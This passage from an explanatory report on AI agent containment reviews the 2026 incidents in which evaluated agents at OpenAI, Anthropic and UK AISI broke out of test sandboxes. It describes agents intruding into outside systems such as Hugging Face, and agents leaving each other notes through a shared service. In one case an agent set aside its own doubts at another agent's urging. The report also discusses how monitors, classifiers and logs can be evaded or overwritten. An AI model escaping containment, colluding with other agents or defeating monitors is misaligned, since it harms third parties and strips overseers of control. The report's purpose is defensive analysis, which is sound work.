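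The boundary has to cover files as well as tools. An agent may leave a file in a project folder that another program runs outside the sandbox after the agent's session has ended. ZTAC therefore requires approval before the agent writes many such files. These rules need regular updates because any new programming tool may treat some other file as instructions.

### Three failures in the summer of 2026

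Evaluations of models' hacking ability led to three incidents that became public in July and August 2026. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the isolation around OpenAI's evaluations failed at a shared software service, which let agents reach OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The monitors that read reasoning were not running at the time. At Anthropic, a testing partner's misconfigured environment left internet access open, and checks on samples of past transcripts missed the resulting intrusions into real systems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave agents internet access without enough control over how they used it, but its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

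In all three cases, the testers had weakened or removed safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. This is a legitimate reason, but it means containment depends entirely on the outer boundary. Anthropic admits that its effort to monitor agents inside the company had missed evaluations, especially third-party ones. OpenAI had monitored most of its internal coding agents and many training runs, but not these tests.

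AISI ran the challenge 122 times, and agents took unauthorised action on the internet in ten of those runs, or about 8%. Someone who watched only a few runs could easily have seen nothing wrong.

Detection took much longer at the two companies. OpenAI's security staff received an alert about unusual use of credentials on 19 July, about a week after the main intrusion into Hugging Face. Anthropic's earliest incident, in April, went undetected for about three months, according to a letter to the company from the office of US Rep. Casar. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed its incident, and could find the April case only because it still had the records.

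OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and gaining forbidden internet access, but the people who led the response to a related outage in early July did not know how significant this was. Monitoring is of little use if the people who see the warnings cannot use the stop control and do not tell anyone who can.

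The outside review cannot establish how this happened. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, which excludes the warnings in May.

OpenAI's agents had used the shared service to leave notes for each other, even though their tasks were unrelated. One agent that had doubts about an action went ahead after another agent told it to. Agents could use any store they can all write to and read from in the same way, including a log. A designer who lets agents read the action log for debugging should therefore show each agent only the entries from its own task.

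### What the developers and AISI changed

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the company's new controls. High-risk programs are no longer allowed to reach the internet, directly or through another service, except for a cached service that certain jobs need. They run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network restrictions, one around the sandbox and one around the wider cluster. Other controls are meant to stop a program from changing its own network restrictions, even if it has taken over a supporting service.

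Anthropic concluded that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It moved its high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation and built a classifier to detect escape attempts. When the classifier finds one, it blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built a modified version for training to avoid teaching models to evade the classifier. The previous section described the same danger for reward code.

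Anthropic also asked outside testers to follow new rules. By default, the test environment may connect only to the model, and the key for that connection must stay outside the environment. Testers should check the settings before every evaluation and first let the model look for weaknesses under close supervision. They should also confirm that each challenge has a solution, because an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it. OpenAI's figures support this last rule. In its evaluation, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had not been solved by any model, but they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

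UK AISI ended its tests, quarantined the environments and cut off all users' access to the models later the same day, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Schneier on Security's *Harvard's Schneier Praises UK AISI's Evaluation of Frontier AI's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) lists the changes AISI planned. On 1 October, AISI published an update on its security changes and the remaining work.

| Organisation | Access and isolation | Monitoring | Stopping |
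|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Approved destinations only; two layers of network limits | Reads the reasoning in all training and evaluation with tools for its most capable models | Staff expected to pause the work if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes |
| Anthropic | No internet by default in cyber tests; keys kept outside | Classifier checks actions in real time | Classifier blocks the action and ends the task |
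| AISI | Tighter control of internet access planned | Real-time monitoring planned | Ended tests and disabled model access in July |

OpenAI's 30-minute rule rightly requires a pause when there is uncertainty, but it may still be slow. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. With the rule's own 30 minutes added, an agent could keep working for an hour before anyone stops it. That would have been a great improvement in July, when the activity lasted for days, but software can do a lot in an hour. OpenAI is working on a system that ends an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the alert.

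Anthropic's classifier acts before any harm occurs, but it must judge every action without a person's help. Small error rates add up over a long evaluation, as they do with refused tool calls, and here a single wrong block ends the task, which may tempt testers to loosen the classifier. Neither company has published false-alarm rates for these controls.

OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company had used findings from the investigation to improve its detection of this kind of behaviour. A monitor will naturally do well on the case its designers studied, and the next incident may look different.

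The boundaries matter partly because predictions about models' behaviour are unreliable. Anthropic says its pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviours involved, including a misconfigured challenge with no permitted solution. Anthropic also reviewed recent internal evaluations and found no case in which a model had broken through its sandbox. It found that models had used several configuration errors, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox.

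The new controls have also slowed research. OpenAI delayed its largest training runs, and some of its research was still waiting for upgrades at the end of August. Anthropic kept some high-risk training environments paused until a person could review them. Earlier in the year, it had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work.

### Advice, company policy and law

Few of these measures are legal requirements. OpenAI can change its 30-minute rule at any time. Anthropic asks outside testers to commit to its rules and can refuse access to those who ignore them, but no regulator checks compliance. The joint guidance from cyber-security agencies in five countries advises organisations to deny agents write access to logs, but it is not binding.

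Technical standards for agents are at an early stage. NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have an initiative on agent standards, and CAISI has summarised public responses to its questions about agent security. OpenAI's guide cites both, along with a proposed internet protocol for identifying and authorising agents, which it describes as an individual draft and not an accepted standard. Companies that build on the draft now may have to change their systems later.

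NIST's older catalogue of controls has more force because US federal agencies must apply it to their information systems. An agency that runs an AI agent therefore has to address AU-9, the requirement to protect logs. A private company may adopt the same control voluntarily or because a customer's contract requires it.

Federal officials still disagree about how much people should supervise agents. MeriTalk (2026) reports on a conference in Washington where an official from Customs and Border Protection said a person must always be involved. An official from the Department of Agriculture doubted that agencies had the staff for this, and preferred restricted privileges and continuous monitoring. Both approaches need a working stop control, but the second relies on it more because nobody approves each step.

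The European Union's AI Act sets binding rules on logging and stop controls only for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that repairs a company's software would usually not be covered. Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 12 will require these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and the organisations that use the systems will have to retain any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law says otherwise. Article 14 will require that the people overseeing a system can interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure.

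A six-month retention period would have been long enough to find Anthropic's April incident in July, whereas a company that deleted its transcripts after 30 days would have had no April transcripts to search. But Article 12 does not specify who may write to the log or require that later changes be detectable. The wording of the Act's separate cybersecurity duty mainly concerns outsiders who exploit a system's weaknesses, not a system that alters its own records. A provider could therefore record every required event and still store the log where the AI system can overwrite it.
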